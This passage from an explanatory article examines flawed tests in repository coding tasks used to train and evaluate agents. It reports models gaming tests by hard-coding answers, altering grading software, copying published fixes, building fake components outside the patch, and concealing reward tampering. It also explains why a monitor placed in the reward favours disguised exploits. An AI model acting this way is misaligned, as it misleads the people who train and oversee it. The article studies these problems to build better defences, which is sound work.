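| Audited, with extra tests for wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Each difference is a little under two standard errors, estimated from the spread between runs, and the average difference of 2.5 points is nearly three. With three runs per set, this is moderate evidence of a real gain for this model. It is stronger evidence than most of the contest comparisons provide, because those used only one training run per test suite. The experiment can't separate the benefit of removing unfair tests from that of replacing unsolvable tasks with hard but solvable ones.

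Adding tests to catch false positives made no clear difference. The new tests covered only 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches in a sample. The benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so they can't show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), another study of repository training, reported a gain from stronger tests. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues, it used 4,889 tasks whose tests were known to be too weak, but trained only one model in each condition.

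*Arctic-SWE* also points out that the filters in earlier training sets look almost entirely for tests that demand too much, rather than tests that accept too much. The newer *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that checks for both. One language model judges whether the task description justifies what the tests require, and another judges whether the tests enforce the behaviour the description requests.

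### Passing by luck and passing by exploit

The patch that blocked "Holiday" was a real attempt at the task with a bug that the tests missed. A model can also write a patch just to pass the tests, without solving the task. If a visible test tries to rename an album to "Summer" when that name is taken, a patch could refuse only the name "Summer". This hard-coded answer would fail if the test used a different name. Other exploits include altering the grading software or copying the original fix from the internet.

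The two kinds of false positive can affect training differently. A missed bug is often specific to one task, so rewarding it may have little effect on the model's work on other tasks. An exploit can work on thousands of tasks that share the same grading software, and each success reinforces the same strategy. The arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues similarly learned to add a rewarded word to every answer.

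Unfair tests make this worse, because when they reject every legitimate solution, only an exploit can earn a reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite *ImpossibleBench* (2026) for evidence that coding agents exploit tests that conflict with the task description.

Evaluations show how often capable models take such shortcuts when they can. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it had solved. After they blocked access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks, so the other 114 successes had probably depended on copying. In later tests with an open network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25.

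Blocking the network removed that shortcut, but when some models couldn't download a software component that the project needed, they occasionally made a fake one outside the patch. The tests passed in the sandbox where the model had worked but failed when the team applied the patch to a clean copy. The paper describes only a handful of these cases, but each would have earned full reward in training.

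Evaluations can't show what happens when training repeatedly rewards this behaviour. Dan and colleagues cite two studies that observed models tampering with their rewards during training and concealing it. One is OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). One natural defence is a monitor, a second model that reads each rollout and cancels the reward if it finds an exploit, but concealment can make exploits harder to find.

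A monitor used in this way becomes part of the verifier and has its own errors. Suppose it catches 95% of obvious exploits but only 30% of disguised ones. A disguised exploit is then 14 times as likely to keep its reward (70% against 5%), so training favours disguise. A trainer can avoid adding this pressure towards disguise by leaving the monitor out of the reward and using its reports to repair the tasks. But the original reward still favours any exploit that works, so the trainer has to keep repairing tasks as the model finds new exploits.

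In their training comparison, Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured only how many repository tasks the models solved, so the results can't show whether a model rewarded for exploiting tests also becomes less trustworthy in other work.

### Which contest remedies carry over

Running programs known to be correct is still the best way to find unfair tests. But a repository task usually comes with only one correct fix, which passes by design, so the builder has to obtain others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had coding agents write them. Dan and colleagues gave each edited set of instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix, and kept the edit only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

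Known wrong solutions, such as the old code and failed or faulty patches by models, are useful too. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write repository tests and rewards it partly for their TPR and TNR on a set of correct and incorrect patches. The old code can also help catch regressions. If the old code and the original fix give the same output on some input but a new patch gives a different one, the patch has probably broken something. Zhang, Xu and colleagues turned such inputs into 493 new tests.

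Hiding the tests prevents a model from copying their expected outputs, but the model may still find answers elsewhere in the repository. The project's later history contains the fix, so Epoch AI deletes that history from the sandbox and blocks network access. Dan and colleagues grade the patch in a clean copy, which discards anything the model changed outside the patch. Catching a fake component inside the patch requires a separate check.

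Repository tasks lack the large archives of labelled programs that exist for contest problems. A typical CodeContests problem has hundreds of programs, while a repository task may have one human fix and a few model-written patches without trusted labels. Eight patches from one model tend to share mistakes, and we can learn little from their failures about the different approaches other programmers might take.

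Repository tasks also lack complete specifications, so it isn't always clear whether a disputed test is right. The builder can repair an unfair test by loosening it, but this may let wrong patches pass. One loosened test that Aggarwal and Hu examined accepted any absolute file path containing the project's name.

The alternative is to add the missing requirement to the issue. On one SWE-Gym task, adding a single sentence raised a model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. But such additions can give away the solution, and they deprive the model of practice in working out what a vague request means. Zhang, Xu and colleagues attempted 588 repairs, of which only 184 passed their checks. Dan and colleagues add a requirement if it describes behaviour, and discard the task if the test depends on how the original developer wrote the code.

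These repairs take a lot of engineers' time. Dan and colleagues needed 404 hours for 731 tasks, and at the same rate 120,000 tasks would take about 66,000 hours. Automated screening may be good enough for much of that work. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude and GPT each read the tasks once, without running any code, and separately agreed with the final verdict on 91% and 95% of them. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks screened only in this way to see whether the gain remains.
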